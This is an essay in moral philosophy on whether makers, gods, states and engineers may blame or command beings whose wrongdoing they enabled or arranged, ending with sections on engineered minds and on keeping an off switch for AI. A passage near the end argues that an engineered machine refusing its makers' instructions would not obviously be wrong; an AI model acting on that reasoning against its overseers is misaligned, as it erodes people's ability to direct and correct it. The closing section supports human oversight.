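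A compatibilist will want to say that God can't blame Ernie because God was involved. Todd replied that involvement disqualifies a critic only if it was wrong or reduced the wrongdoer's freedom. God did nothing wrong, since he was bringing about an extremely good world, and compatibilists can't say God took away Ernie's freedom.

### Why Diana can't complain

King objects that Todd's explanation covers too many people. If Ernie isn't responsible, his victim's family have no more right to blame him than Diana has. But Diana blaming him is especially outrageous, so the explanation should involve her. Todd could answer that Diana's complaint simply reminds us how little the murder had to do with Ernie. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why people who remain convinced of Ernie's guilt think Diana should keep quiet.

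Michael McKenna argues in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* (2018) that Diana can't blame Ernie because she intended to make him do wrong. This seems to be at least part of the reason. Suppose she had put the zygote together without working out how it would turn out. In a deterministic universe, she would still have set off everything Ernie did, but the murder could shock her as much as anyone, and it would not be odd for her to say so.

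Another compatibilist reply is that Diana would be blaming Ernie in bad faith. People who blame a murderer present themselves as opposing what he did. Diana wanted this murder and planned it for thirty years, down to the thoughts that would lead Ernie to commit it, so she would only be pretending to oppose it. This explains why a malicious Diana can't blame Ernie, but it is harder to apply to a Diana who hates murder and arranged this one as the only way to save a hundred other people. A compatibilist could say that even she favoured this particular murder, though she is against murder in general.

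King thinks people can lose standing without doing anything wrong. In his example, Charlie takes his friend Linus to a restaurant next door to a wonderful ice cream shop. Charlie knows Linus loves sweets and is trying to lose weight. After dinner, Linus buys ice cream. His family may reproach him for giving up on his diet, but if Charlie does so, Linus can fairly answer that Charlie knew how hard it would be for him and brought him there anyway. King says Charlie may still have done nothing wrong, since he might reasonably have expected Linus to resist.

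The example isn't quite convincing. If Charlie could just as easily have chosen another restaurant, he was a little thoughtless, and that may be why he can't complain. But if every other restaurant in town was closed, he seems free to remind Linus of his promise to his wife to stick to the diet.

In another of King's examples, Abe and Beatrix are on a police team rescuing hostages, and their plan requires Beatrix to assault a kidnapper. Abe can't blame her for the assault, because he agreed to it. But if the assault was necessary to free the hostages, she did nothing wrong, and nobody else can blame her either. To be an example of lost standing, the case would need a wrongdoer whom other people may blame.

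### Steffen and Jonas

In his 2018 paper on God, Todd argues that nobody loses standing to blame merely by being involved in the wrongdoing. Some of the retorts Cohen discusses, such as "you forced me to do it", work by showing that the speaker wasn't responsible, so nobody can blame him. Others, such as "you ordered me to do it" and "you gave me the means", leave him responsible. Todd thinks these work only if they show that the critic doesn't really care about the values he appeals to.

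He supports this with an example about two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Steffen, who believes in what the camp is doing, hears a rumour of an escape and orders a guard, Thomas, to check the fence and sound the alarm if he sees anyone. Thomas finds prisoners escaping and sounds the alarm, and they are caught and killed. Thomas should have let them go, but Steffen obviously can't blame him.

Jonas gives Thomas the same order, with the same result. But Jonas secretly opposes the Nazis and uses his position to save as many prisoners as he can. He would give himself away if he sent nobody to the fence, so he picks Thomas as the guard most likely to show mercy. When the alarm sounds, it seems reasonable for Jonas to condemn him. If Thomas protests that he was following orders, Jonas can say that he should have disobeyed them.

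Both commanders were involved to the same degree, so involvement alone can't explain why only Steffen loses his standing. Todd concludes that a critic's standing depends on his commitment to the values the deed violates, which means accepting those values as genuine and being at least somewhat motivated to live by them. A person can show that he lacks this commitment through his own bad behaviour or his part in someone else's. On this view, Cohen's two retorts amount to the same complaint.

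The view also explains how someone can regain his standing. If Steffen came to see after the war that the camp was evil, he could condemn Thomas as long as he also condemned himself.

Jonas hoped Thomas would disobey him. The case is harder when someone has good values but still hopes the other person will do wrong. Capes describes such a case in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*. Gangsters have kidnapped the children of Jen, a psychologist. To get them back, she must make somebody angry enough to hit her in the face, without telling him why. Her patient George is gentle and has never hit anyone, but he is very sensitive about his looks. Jen insults his appearance until he loses his temper and slaps her. The gangsters return her children.

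George wasn't bound to hit Jen, and he knew it was wrong, so he deserves at least a little blame. But suppose Jen later sends her recording of the session to the police and presses charges. She seems to be behaving very badly, even though she was probably justified in provoking him. George could tell her that she can't do everything in her power to make him hit her and then condemn him for it.

This is better evidence than King's examples that a person can lose standing without being at fault. It also suggests that Todd's condition is too weak, since Jen is committed to peaceful behaviour and dislikes violence as much as Jonas does. Capes argues that blaming someone expresses opposition to what he did, and that Jen can't honestly express this because, all things considered, she wanted George to hit her. So a critic needs to oppose the particular act, not just acts of that kind.

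Todd gives an example that seems to count against this. Bob knows that Fred keeps burgling his house but can't prove it. He invites Fred over and leaves something expensive where Fred will see it and a camera will film him taking it. Fred takes it, and surely Bob may blame him. Capes replies that we are really thinking of the earlier burglaries, which Bob did nothing to encourage.

A hotel owner leaves money in a room on a new porter's first day. If she is hoping he will hand it in, she can be angry when he pockets it. If she wants an excuse to dismiss him and has chosen the amount she thinks will tempt him most, her anger seems fake. The porter is equally guilty in both cases and has never stolen from her before, so Capes seems right that it matters what the owner wanted.

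Jen is in one way worse off than Steffen. He can recover his standing by admitting he was wrong, but she can't, because she wasn't wrong and would do the same again. She can tell George that he had a good excuse for losing his temper, apologise for using him and leave it to other people to criticise him.

### Blame and the problem of evil

Todd distinguishes the question of whether God may blame people from the problem of evil, which is the problem of how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow so much evil. The two are easy to confuse, but Todd shows that either could be solved without the other.

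If Cohen is right that faultless involvement can disqualify a critic, God might be fully justified in letting people do wrong and still be in no position to blame them for it, much as Jen is with George. On the other hand, a creator who wasn't perfect might still have the standing to blame people, since most of us think we may sometimes complain about each other even though hardly anyone is perfect. Todd notes that Jesus may have disagreed, since he told the people who wanted to stone an adulteress that whoever was without sin, not just without adultery, could throw the first stone.

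How involved God is in human wrongdoing depends on how he governs the world. Todd considers two very different accounts.

According to open theism, God gives people a freedom that is incompatible with determinism. Even he can't know in advance what they will freely do, so he takes a risk in making them. Todd thinks this God clearly keeps his standing to judge them, because all he does is create the circumstances in which they act and not prevent them from acting badly.

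Derk Pereboom cites a 2002 study from New Zealand of boys who had a weak version of a gene that affects mood and aggression. Of those who had also suffered abuse, 85 per cent turned to criminal or antisocial behaviour. God could have prevented both the genetic defect and the abuse, so Pereboom thinks it would be somewhat disingenuous of God to express frustration at how the boys behave.

Todd gives two answers. First, God knows exactly how much the gene and the abuse reduced each boy's responsibility, and would blame neither boy more than he deserves. Second, failing to prevent a wrong doesn't always mean accepting it. Suppose a terrorist tells Nigel that he will kill twenty people unless Nigel kills five. Nigel refuses, and the terrorist kills the twenty. Nigel can certainly blame the terrorist.

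But Nigel could have prevented the murders only by committing five himself, whereas God could have repaired the gene without harming anyone or, apparently, making anyone less free. If a lifeguard watches one swimmer drown another when he could stop it by blowing his whistle, we will doubt that he cares much about drowning, and we won't take his outrage afterwards seriously. So on Todd's own account, it matters how good God's reasons were for not intervening. They must be good enough to show that he cares, though they needn't be good enough to make him perfect. The two problems are different, but they are less independent than Todd suggests.

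### God as author

Theological determinism is the view that God determines every event in history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* lists Augustine, Aquinas, Calvin and Leibniz among those who seem to have held it at some point. The view strengthens the challenge from Paul's objector, who asked why God still finds fault if nobody can resist his will.

Todd compares the God of this theory to an author who writes a script for the whole universe and then brings it to life. An author who includes a stabbing in a story needn't approve of stabbing. Likewise, God may hate lies and still include some because the best script requires them. When people tell those lies, he can condemn them without changing his mind.

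Todd uses this to answer two critics. The philosopher William Hasker thinks a God who was angry about events that were just as he wished would have "something like schizophrenia". Todd replies that God prefers this world to every other as a whole, not in every detail. Albert Einstein wrote that if every human action was also God's work, then in punishing people God would be "passing judgment on himself". Todd replies that God makes it the case that Jones lies, but God doesn't lie. God may criticise Jones for lying and still be pleased with his own decision to include the lie.

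The compatibilist philosopher Paul Russell thinks that people in such a world could be responsible to each other but not to the God who controlled them. Todd finds this absurd. He argues that if God has made people free and responsible, he has already put enough distance between himself and them to blame them. Anyone who denies this, Todd thinks, must be assuming, as incompatibilists do, that they aren't really free.

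Todd, an incompatibilist, thinks only that compatibilists ought to accept that a God who determined everything could blame people. He thinks anyone who finds this conclusion unbelievable should give up compatibilism. Cyr thinks compatibilists can reasonably accept it, though he says the details still need working out.

### Could God blame people in good faith?

In *Determinism and Divine Blame*, Churchill (2017) argues that a God who determined everything could blame people without being insincere. As Capes reports, Churchill thinks the difficulty comes from assuming that blame includes a shocked demand for an explanation, such as "How could you do this?" God couldn't sincerely ask Peter that, since Peter did it ultimately because God determined that he would. But people can blame without asking anything. Hamlet, for example, is furious with Claudius and has no interest in hearing his side.

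This may defend God's anger, but only by giving up his demand that people answer for themselves, which is an important part of what many religious people expect from him. Rabbi Elazar says that everyone will have to give God an account of themselves. If God determined everything people do, he would be asking them to account for his own decisions.

Churchill also mentions novelists who say they get angry with their characters, though they control everything the characters do. Capes replies that these writers are probably imagining that the characters are independent people. And even if we can understand how God could feel angry with someone he had determined to sin, that doesn't make his anger appropriate.

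Capes thinks the real problem is that God would be in Jen's position. Like her, God wants someone to do wrong for the sake of a greater good, and makes sure they do. He may dislike lying in general, but he can't honestly oppose the lie he arranged for Jones to tell. So Capes accepts the first premise of Todd's 2012 argument and rejects the second. God couldn't blame the people whose wrongs he determined, even if they were fully responsible, because blaming them would be in bad faith.

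A theological determinist could say that God only foresees people's sins as side effects of his plan. Capes considers a father who makes his children go to a family party, though he knows they will probably sulk and be rude. The father may still tell them off when they do. But he can't make them behave well without taking away their freedom, whereas God can if compatibilism is true. Capes infers that if God determines people to sin anyway, it must be because his plan needs their sins.

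King also argues that if God could have made an equally good world without the murder Ernie committed, God was wrong to include it. If he couldn't, then the murder was necessary for a greater good, and Ernie can say that he was justified, or at least that God can't object. King compares this with a case in which Cain shoots a man he takes for his enemy Abel, but who is actually a terrorist about to kill millions. Seth, who knew this and hoped Cain would fire, seems badly placed to blame Cain.

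However, Seth can surely still condemn Cain for trying to murder Abel. He is glad that the terrorist is dead, but he needn't be glad that Cain is the kind of man who hunts down his enemies. God could similarly welcome the results of Ernie's act and condemn his selfishness if God had merely come across Ernie, as Seth came across Cain. But under theological determinism, God also chose Ernie's selfishness for the sake of the same plan.

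So whether the God of theological determinism can blame people depends largely on whether Jen can blame George. She can still conclude that he acted wrongly. She might even help him learn to control his temper, as long as she admits what she did. But her indignation seems dishonest. If that is right, a God who determined people's sins could know that they were guilty and try to reform them, but he would have no right to be angry.

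### Supplying, risking, foreseeing and arranging

Makers of wrongdoers are usually much less involved than Diana. Suppose the agent's maker gave it eyes, hands and the ability to decide for itself. The agent used all of these to open the sluice, but it also used them for everything else it did. In one of King's examples, Lucy borrows a rifle from Franklin, lies about what she wants it for and shoots somebody. Franklin may still blame her, even though he lent her the rifle. A maker who only supplied abilities is in an even better position to blame, because hands have many more innocent uses than rifles.

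Next, suppose the maker knew that about one in a hundred agents of this type turns out spiteful, and he decided that the other ninety-nine were worth the risk. The God of open theism takes a similar gamble, and so do parents. If the maker took reasonable care, his decision doesn't suggest that he is indifferent to ruined crops, so he may blame the agent. If he was careless, the neighbour has a complaint against him as well. But he was careless rather than spiteful, and he can admit his own fault while objecting to the agent's. He may have to pay for some of the damage and still be free to criticise the agent for the rest.

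A maker might instead have known for certain that this agent would open the sluice one day, and made it because it would also rescue forty people from a fire. Molinist theologians think God is often in this position. They believe that people act freely, but that God knows what any possible person would freely do in any situation and uses this knowledge to guide history. Capes thinks such a God may keep his standing to judge, as long as he doesn't put people in situations because he wants them to sin.

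Foreseeing a wrong can still count against a maker. King thinks Franklin does lose his standing if Lucy doesn't lie and he has every reason to expect her to misuse the rifle. Franklin differs from Jen because he doesn't want anybody shot, but he could have prevented the shooting by saying no. The father at the family party had no such easy way to prevent his children's rudeness. So the agent's maker should be able to explain why he didn't put a lock on the sluice. If he could have added one in five minutes and didn't bother, the agent can fairly doubt how much the maker cares about the neighbour's crop.

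Finally, suppose the maker gave the agent its spite so that it would flood that particular field. He can't blame the agent in good faith, at least until he is ready to condemn himself too. A parent who neglects a child loses authority for a different reason, since someone could arrange a wrong while looking after the wrongdoer devotedly.

Arranging for someone to do wrong is also different from having made them. Jen didn't make George, and Iago, who tricks Othello into killing his wife in Shakespeare's play, didn't make Othello. A passer-by who spent all afternoon goading the agent into opening the gate would have as little right to complain as a maker who had designed it to open the gate. Makers, and creators most of all, are in an unusually good position to arrange what others will do, though ordinary parents could hardly arrange a particular crime thirty years ahead.

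If a maker arranged for the agent he made to cause a flood, he may still close the gate to stop the water, but his neighbour can demand that both of them answer for the flood.

### The complicit state

Todd points out that Victor Tadros, Antony Duff and Gary Watson have discussed whether a state may hold people criminally responsible for crimes in which it was arguably complicit. He calls this question importantly parallel to the problem about God, but doesn't say how close he thinks the parallel is.

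Suppose a city neglects a housing estate for twenty years, until it has no decent school and hardly any jobs. A boy who grew up there robs a shop. He knew it was wrong and could have stayed at home, and the shopkeeper may blame him as much as she likes. But when the prosecutor asks on the city's behalf how he could do such a thing, he might reasonably reply that the city's neglect made it more likely.

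The city didn't want the boy to rob anyone, so it is more like Franklin, who could see what would probably happen and could have prevented it. If a police officer had spent weeks talking the boy into the robbery in order to arrest him, the police would be more like Jen, but without the excuse of the kidnapped children. The state would then find it much harder to condemn the boy in good faith.

The agent's maker is easier to replace as judge than a state is. If the city's courts refuse to try the boy, there may be nobody else who can, and the shopkeeper will have no protection. In Lacey and Pickard's example, an older brother who had provoked his sister could still send her to her room. Similarly, the city can probably still stop the boy from robbing shops and make him repay what he took. Its right to condemn him is more doubtful, but it might recover some of that right by admitting in court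 its own part in what he did and doing something about the estate, much as Steffen could by condemning himself.

God would be in a more awkward position than the city if he had determined the robbery. No higher court could take over from him either, and if he is perfect, he has no fault to admit, so he can't recover his standing as a city can.

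## Cases on which the positions disagree

Suppose the agent's maker has everything that anyone has offered as a ground for judging it. He created it from nothing and looks after it well. He is strong, wise and good, he could close the gate in a moment, and he had no part in the flood. Almost everyone in the debate would let him judge the agent, so he is no help in choosing between the grounds. It is more useful to change one thing about him at a time:

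- The cruel creator has full creative power but enjoys hurting what he makes.
- The deserter left the agent on its first day and has just come back.
- The stranger is as strong, wise and good as the original maker, but made nobody and has never met the agent before.
- The powerless maker brought the agent up and is as good as ever, but he can't close the gate, pay for the crop or hold the agent back.
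- The arranger gave the agent its spite so that it would flood this field.

Each row of the table shows what would follow if one position were right and no other ground counted. "All three" means the rights to blame the agent, punish it and repair the damage. A person can have one of these rights without being strong enough to use it.

| Position | Cruel creator | Deserter | Stranger | Powerless maker | Arranger |
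|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making is enough | all three | all three | none | all three | all three |
| Ownership | all three | all three, unless leaving gave it up | none | all three | all three |
| Gratitude | none, if the agent's life is wretched | all three, if its life is good | none | all three | none |
| A parent's duties | none | none | none | whatever improves the agent | whatever improves the agent |
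| Power | all three | all three | all three | none | all three |
| Wisdom and goodness | none | none, unless he had to leave | all three | all three | all three, if his reasons were good |
| Capacity | repair | repair | repair | none | repair |
| The victim's claim | only help the neighbour | only help the neighbour | only help the neighbour | only help the neighbour | only help the neighbour |
| Involvement counts against a judge | may lose blame | may lose blame | keeps blame | keeps blame | loses blame |

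The victim's row is the same throughout because none of the five is the neighbour. The last row only removes rights. Its entries for the cruel creator and the deserter use "may" because cruelty or neglect could have helped make the agent spiteful.

Taken literally, the rows for making and ownership imply that the stranger may not close the gate. Few believers in a maker's right would accept this, and they can avoid it by letting anyone repair a harm while reserving blame and punishment for the maker. We can test that view by comparing the stranger with the original maker once the water has stopped. Both are perfectly fair, and both think anything from one to two weeks of mending fences would be just, but the maker prefers one week and the stranger prefers two. If having made the agent counts for anything, the maker's preference should decide the penalty. But the neighbour, who owns the fences,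 seems to have a better claim to choose than either of them.

The cruel creator might order the agent to mend the fences because he will enjoy watching, even though a good judge would have given the same order. The agent should mend them if it owes that to the neighbour, but it is hard to see what the creator's order adds to that obligation. A defender of the maker's right could reasonably reply that a creator forfeits it by being cruel, but would then have to give up the comparison with a potter, who forfeits nothing by smashing pots for fun.

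The case of the deserter, who makes an agent and then leaves it, shows how making differs from ownership. A man who leaves a bicycle by the road with a sign saying "free" can't reclaim it from the girl who mends it, though he could if he had merely left it locked up at the station for a year. Whether the deserter still owns the agent likewise depends on whether he meant to give it up. If making the agent is enough to give him the right to judge it, his intentions don't matter, because he will always be its maker. Neither answer seems right. If he comes back after ten years and starts giving orders, the agent has no reason to care whether he always meant to return.

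Some theologians believe in a God rather like the powerless maker. The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne thought that God persuades his creatures and can't force them, which would help explain why there is so much evil. On Hobbes's account, such a God would have no right over anybody. But his weakness gives him better standing to blame them. An all-powerful maker has to explain why he let the agent open the gate, but the powerless maker did all he could. If he tells the agent from his bed that it should be ashamed, it can't reply that he let it happen.

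On Swinburne's version of the gratitude account, an agent that wrongs its neighbour misuses what its maker gave it. But the arranger gave the agent its spite so that it would wrong its neighbour. From his point of view, then, it has used the gift as he intended.

### Can anyone own a person?

People who believe that God owns human beings usually agree with their critics that no human being can own another. A believer who would make an exception for a human being who had designed and built a person thinks that making gives ownership, and must accept that anyone able to build people could rightfully keep them as slaves. A believer who would not make that exception is relying mainly on God's superiority to human beings, rather than on God's having made them.

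The critic also has to explain self-ownership. Many people who deny that anyone else can own them say that they own themselves, which suggests that a person can be owned. Nozick thought a free society would even let a man sell himself into slavery. Locke disagreed because he thought nobody has enough power over his own life to give it to someone else, but he believed this partly because he thought people's lives belong to God. A critic who rejects God's ownership needs another reason why people can't sell themselves, or else she should accept that one person can own another by consent. Even then, a maker wouldn't own a being just by making it, because the being can't consent before it exists.

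Franklin-Hall notes that Locke's own theory makes an exception for wrongdoers, who can forfeit their right not to be owned. Locke was thinking of aggressors captured in a just war. Their captor may kill them for what they did, so he may put them to work instead. His power over them comes from his right to punish them. Defenders of the property argument reason in the opposite direction, from God's ownership of people to his right to punish them.

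### Does origin add anything to care?

In the Bible, two women each claim to be a baby's mother, and King Solomon calls for a sword to cut the baby in half. One of the women begs Solomon to give the baby to her rival, and he concludes from her care for him that she is his birth mother.

In Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, a governor's wife flees a revolt and leaves her son behind, and a kitchen maid called Grusha risks her life to bring him up. The mother later wants him back because her husband's estate comes with him. The judge puts the boy in a chalk circle and tells each woman to pull him. Grusha lets go for fear of hurting him, and the judge gives him to her.

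Most audiences are on Grusha's side, but Brecht makes it easy for them by giving her a greedy rival. Someone who thinks origin matters could say the governor's wife had a claim and forfeited it. A fairer test is a case in which a hospital sends two couples home with each other's babies and discovers the mistake six years later. All four adults are good parents. Anyone who thinks the birth parents should now have some say in the children's lives thinks origin counts for something in addition to care.

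But suppose one of the boys broke a window last week. It would be very odd for his birth parents, who are meeting him for the first time, to tell him off for it. Any claim they have is a claim to start looking after him, which might later give them the right to tell him off.

If the birth mother's word still seemed to count for more after both families had shared the boys' upbringing for years, someone who thinks that only care matters should reconsider. Many adopted people look for their birth parents, which suggests that origin matters to them. But this is better evidence that a child can have a special complaint against the people who made him than that those people have any authority over him.

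### Does permission to repair include a right to blame?

Being allowed to repair a harm does not by itself entitle someone to blame whoever caused it. If the stranger may knock the agent down to keep it away from the gate, surely they may also shout at it, which does less harm. But they may use force only while it is needed, and must let the agent get up once the gate is closed. People do most of their blaming afterwards, when this permission has ended.

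Suppose a rebuke would make the agent run off and open another gate. If the right to blame were only part of the right to repair, the stranger would have no right to rebuke the agent, because the rebuke would lead to more damage. It seems more natural to say that the agent deserves the rebuke but the stranger should wait to deliver it. Someone who agrees has a reason to think the two rights are separate.

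Victims often want more than their losses back. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which began its hearings in 1996, could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed the political crimes they had committed under apartheid, even if they showed no remorse. Similarly, if a stranger replants the neighbour's field but won't say whether anybody wronged her, she may feel that something is still missing.

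If so, repairing a wrong can involve saying that it was a wrong. But saying so is only assessment, which anybody may make. To show that the stranger also needs a right to blame, a defender would have to find a victim whose loss remains partly unrepaired until somebody is angry on her behalf. There may be such victims, particularly among people whose neighbours looked away when they were attacked. But any neighbour's anger would help them, so it would be strange to wait for the anger of the attacker's maker.

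### Does faultless involvement disqualify a judge?

Courts sometimes treat a judge's earlier involvement in a case as a reason to step aside, even if the judge did nothing wrong. As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he took part in a ruling on Williams's case. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that he should have withdrawn, without needing to find that he had done anything wrong as a prosecutor.

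The Court's ruling is a reason to doubt that involvement matters only when it is wrongful, at least for human judges. But the Court was worried about bias, and a perfectly impartial God would have none. The ruling was also about who may decide a case, and someone unfit to decide a case can still be entitled to complain about the crime.

To test blame separately, suppose the arranger knew the reservoir was about to burst, and that having the agent flood this field was the only way to save the village. A villager who had no part in the plan, but is as glad as the arranger that it worked, can sincerely say that the agent acted out of spite and deserves no thanks. If the arranger sounds insincere when he says the same thing, it is because he chose the spite he is complaining about, not because he is glad about the flood, since the villager is glad too.

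Someone who thinks involvement disqualifies the maker could ask whether he might regain his standing by telling the agent everything. If his criticism then seems as legitimate as the villager's, the problem was his secrecy, not his involvement. In Capes's example, Jen provokes a gentle patient into slapping her. She could explain about her kidnapped children and still have no standing to be indignant with him, which suggests that a confession wouldn't be enough.

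### A rational being made by engineers

In the sixth case, the agent at the sluice is a machine whose mind was designed by engineers. It understands what it is doing, knows right from wrong and can act on that knowledge. Everything that follows assumes that someone has built such a machine. Whether anyone could is a separate question.

In 2025, the philosopher Joshua Brecka pointed out that a case like this can test beliefs about God. Many theists hold that people owe God worship, obedience and gratitude because he created them. If creating someone is enough to produce these obligations, then the machine should owe its engineers the same things, including worship. If it doesn't owe them worship, Brecka thinks, this is some evidence that people don't owe God worship for creating them. He applies the same reasoning to praise and gratitude, and it works for obedience too.

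Few people will think the machine ought to worship the software company that made it. Whether it ought to obey is less clear, because people expect machines to follow instructions. But a washing machine obeys only in the sense that it works. Suppose the engineers told this machine to spend the morning chopping wood for them, though it had made no agreement with them and would rather read. It is hard to see why refusing would be wrong.

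Someone who is certain that people owe God worship because he made them could instead conclude that the machine would owe its engineers worship. Brecka mentions this as a novel view that a believer might adopt to be consistent. He also compares the duties of God and the engineers. If the engineers would have to promote the machine's well-being, it is harder to explain why God lets people suffer. But if God has no such duty to people, perhaps the engineers would have none to the machine.

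A believer can reply that God and the engineers are too different for the test to work. The engineers aren't perfectly good, as Brecka acknowledges, and perhaps that is why the machine owes them no worship. If perfection alone would make them deserve worship, then it doesn't matter that they made the machine. But a believer could say that a being must be both perfect and our maker to deserve our worship, and the test can't refute this because no engineer is perfect.

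He would still need to explain how making and goodness work together. Neither a machine with a kind maker nor one with a selfish maker seems to have even a slight duty to chop wood, though the first might like its maker more and owe her more thanks. If a little goodness had a little effect, one might expect the first machine to have more of a duty to obey than the second.

The engineers also don't create anything from nothing. They use silicon and electricity, whose behaviour they didn't choose, so in Locke's terms they may be only producers. A believer could accept the test's result for producers and deny that it applies to God. But if the engineers learned to create the silicon from nothing as well, the machine's mind would be exactly the same, and it is hard to believe that the machine would have more duties.

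Many theists think that God keeps people in existence from one moment to the next, which no mother does for her grown son. But engineers might do something similar for a mind that existed only while they kept a computer running. Brecka makes this point when paraphrasing the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Locke's problem with engineers

In a note, Franklin-Hall asks whether people who designed the nature of a rational being, through bioengineering or artificial intelligence, would have the rights of a creator. He thinks Locke may have been too pessimistic in assuming that nobody could ever understand enough to design such a being.

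Locke's view of nature makes engineered minds a harder case for him than they would have been for Aquinas. Aquinas held that creating a living thing means giving it its form or soul, and that only God can create. Locke thought a thing's nature is just the arrangement of its parts. So engineers who deliberately arranged the parts of a mind, and knew what each part was for, would have determined its nature in much the way Locke thought only God could.

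Franklin-Hall suggests Locke might answer that the engineers are God's workmanship, so anything they make is God's too. But he admits that this would make Locke's argument about fathers' ignorance of anatomy rather pointless, because children would be God's even if their fathers understood anatomy.

Locke has a better answer in a passage about monkeys, which Franklin-Hall quotes for a different purpose. Locke says that in moral discussions, "man" means any bodily creature that can reason. A monkey that could understand general ideas and draw conclusions from them would be subject to the moral law, and would be a man in that sense. The machine would also be a man by this definition. It would then be its engineers' equal, and they could not own it, just as they could not own each other.

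This would also protect the engineers if the machine became much cleverer than they were. Locke admits that the gap in understanding between some people is wider than the gap between some people and some animals, but he doesn't think this gives the wise a right to rule the simple. For him, equality requires only that a person can understand the law that applies to him.

### The robot and the magazine

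*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, describes a man who builds a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and spends $10 a month maintaining it. After a couple of years, he decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that he can't kill it for the sake of a magazine. He calls it an ingrate and says it owes him its life. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people would owe such a machine more than they owe a human stranger.

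Schwitzgebel and Garza think he has this backwards. They compare his relationship to the robot with a parent's relationship to a child, or a god's to a creature. He is responsible for the robot's existence and, to a large extent, for whether its life goes well, so he has duties to it that he doesn't have to strangers.

If they are right, making a being does matter, but mostly because it gives the being and others claims against its maker. Suppose the engineers gave the machine a foul temper because they were too rushed to test it. The machine could ask them to help it change, and the neighbour could ask them to pay for her crop. But their duties to the machine wouldn't obviously give them authority over it. The step from duties to authority is also the weak point in Hadsell's argument about God.

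### Dobb and his creatures

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a maker who asks for nothing in return. "Non Serviam" (1971), whose title is Latin for "I will not serve", is a review of an imaginary book. The book's fictional author, Professor Dobb, studies rational beings who live inside a computer and know nothing of the world outside, and he listens to them debate whether they have a creator. One of them, ADAN, argues that a just creator who left his existence in doubt couldn't punish anyone for failing to believe in him or serve him. ADAN also thinks that someone who does evil is a scoundrel whether or not there is a creator.

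Dobb agrees. He says he could extend the machine to include an afterlife, where he would reward the beings who had believed in him and punish the rest, but he thinks that would be shameful. He doesn't expect them to love him for having made them. The most he can do for them is delay the day the university stops paying for the electricity and switches the machine off.

Dobb's opinion doesn't prove much, since Lem chose it for him. A theist could also object that Dobb, an embarrassed professor who has to pay for electricity, is a poor model for God. But ADAN's point about scoundrels doesn't depend on what Dobb is like. The beings in the computer can already hold each other to account, and they wouldn't become any guiltier if Dobb revealed himself to them.

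### The golem of Chełm

In Jewish legend, a golem is an obedient creature that someone makes out of earth and brings to life. A 2026 essay in Public Discourse retells the story of Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, in Poland, whose golem grew so big that he feared it would destroy the world. He turned it back into dust, and it scratched his face as it fell. In the essay's interpretation, the scratch shows that Elijah was responsible for everything the golem had done, because it couldn't answer for itself.

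In an older story from the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava makes a golem and sends it to his colleague Zeira. Zeira speaks to it, gets no answer and tells it to return to dust, without hesitating, although he didn't make it. If the golem had been able to explain itself, both Zeira and Rava would have had good reason to hesitate before destroying it.

The machine at the sluice can answer for itself, so it isn't a golem in this sense. Public Discourse also describes a Talmudic rule about fire that may fit it better. A man whose fire spreads to his neighbour's field has to pay for the damage. But if he sends the fire with a competent adult, he isn't responsible for the damage, because that person could have refused. By this reasoning, the engineers would be less responsible for what their machine did if it was a moral agent than if it was a golem.

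That rule seems fair to engineers who took proper care. It is much too lenient on the arranger, since it would also excuse Diana, the goddess who designed a man to commit a murder. A free choice by the machine might reduce what its engineers have to pay without restoring their standing to blame it.

Makers may be tempted to call a machine an agent only when it suits them. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a discount, and the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable. If the machine at the sluice is responsible for what it does, its engineers may say so when the neighbour asks them for money, but they must also treat it as a responsible agent when they want it to chop their wood.

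Some people will think the case is impossible. Public Discourse argues that today's AI systems can't be moral agents because no Creator gave them a soul. If that is true of every machine people could ever build, engineers can make only golems and will always have to answer for them.

### Keeping an off switch

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asks its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, because training may have left Claude with flawed values and people can't yet verify whether it did. Anthropic says these constraints come from "practical necessity" and gives its own official decision-making processes the final say. It compares itself to a parent only with reservations, because it has a commercial incentive and far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. It leaves open what it and Claude owe each other.

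A ground of this kind could also apply to the machine at the sluice. If nobody can tell whether its values are sound, its engineers have a reason to keep an off switch, and everyone who lives below the reservoir has a reason to want one. That reason would weaken as people learned to check the machine's values. It supports stopping and correcting the machine much better than it supports blaming or punishing it, because it would apply equally to a machine that had never done anything wrong.
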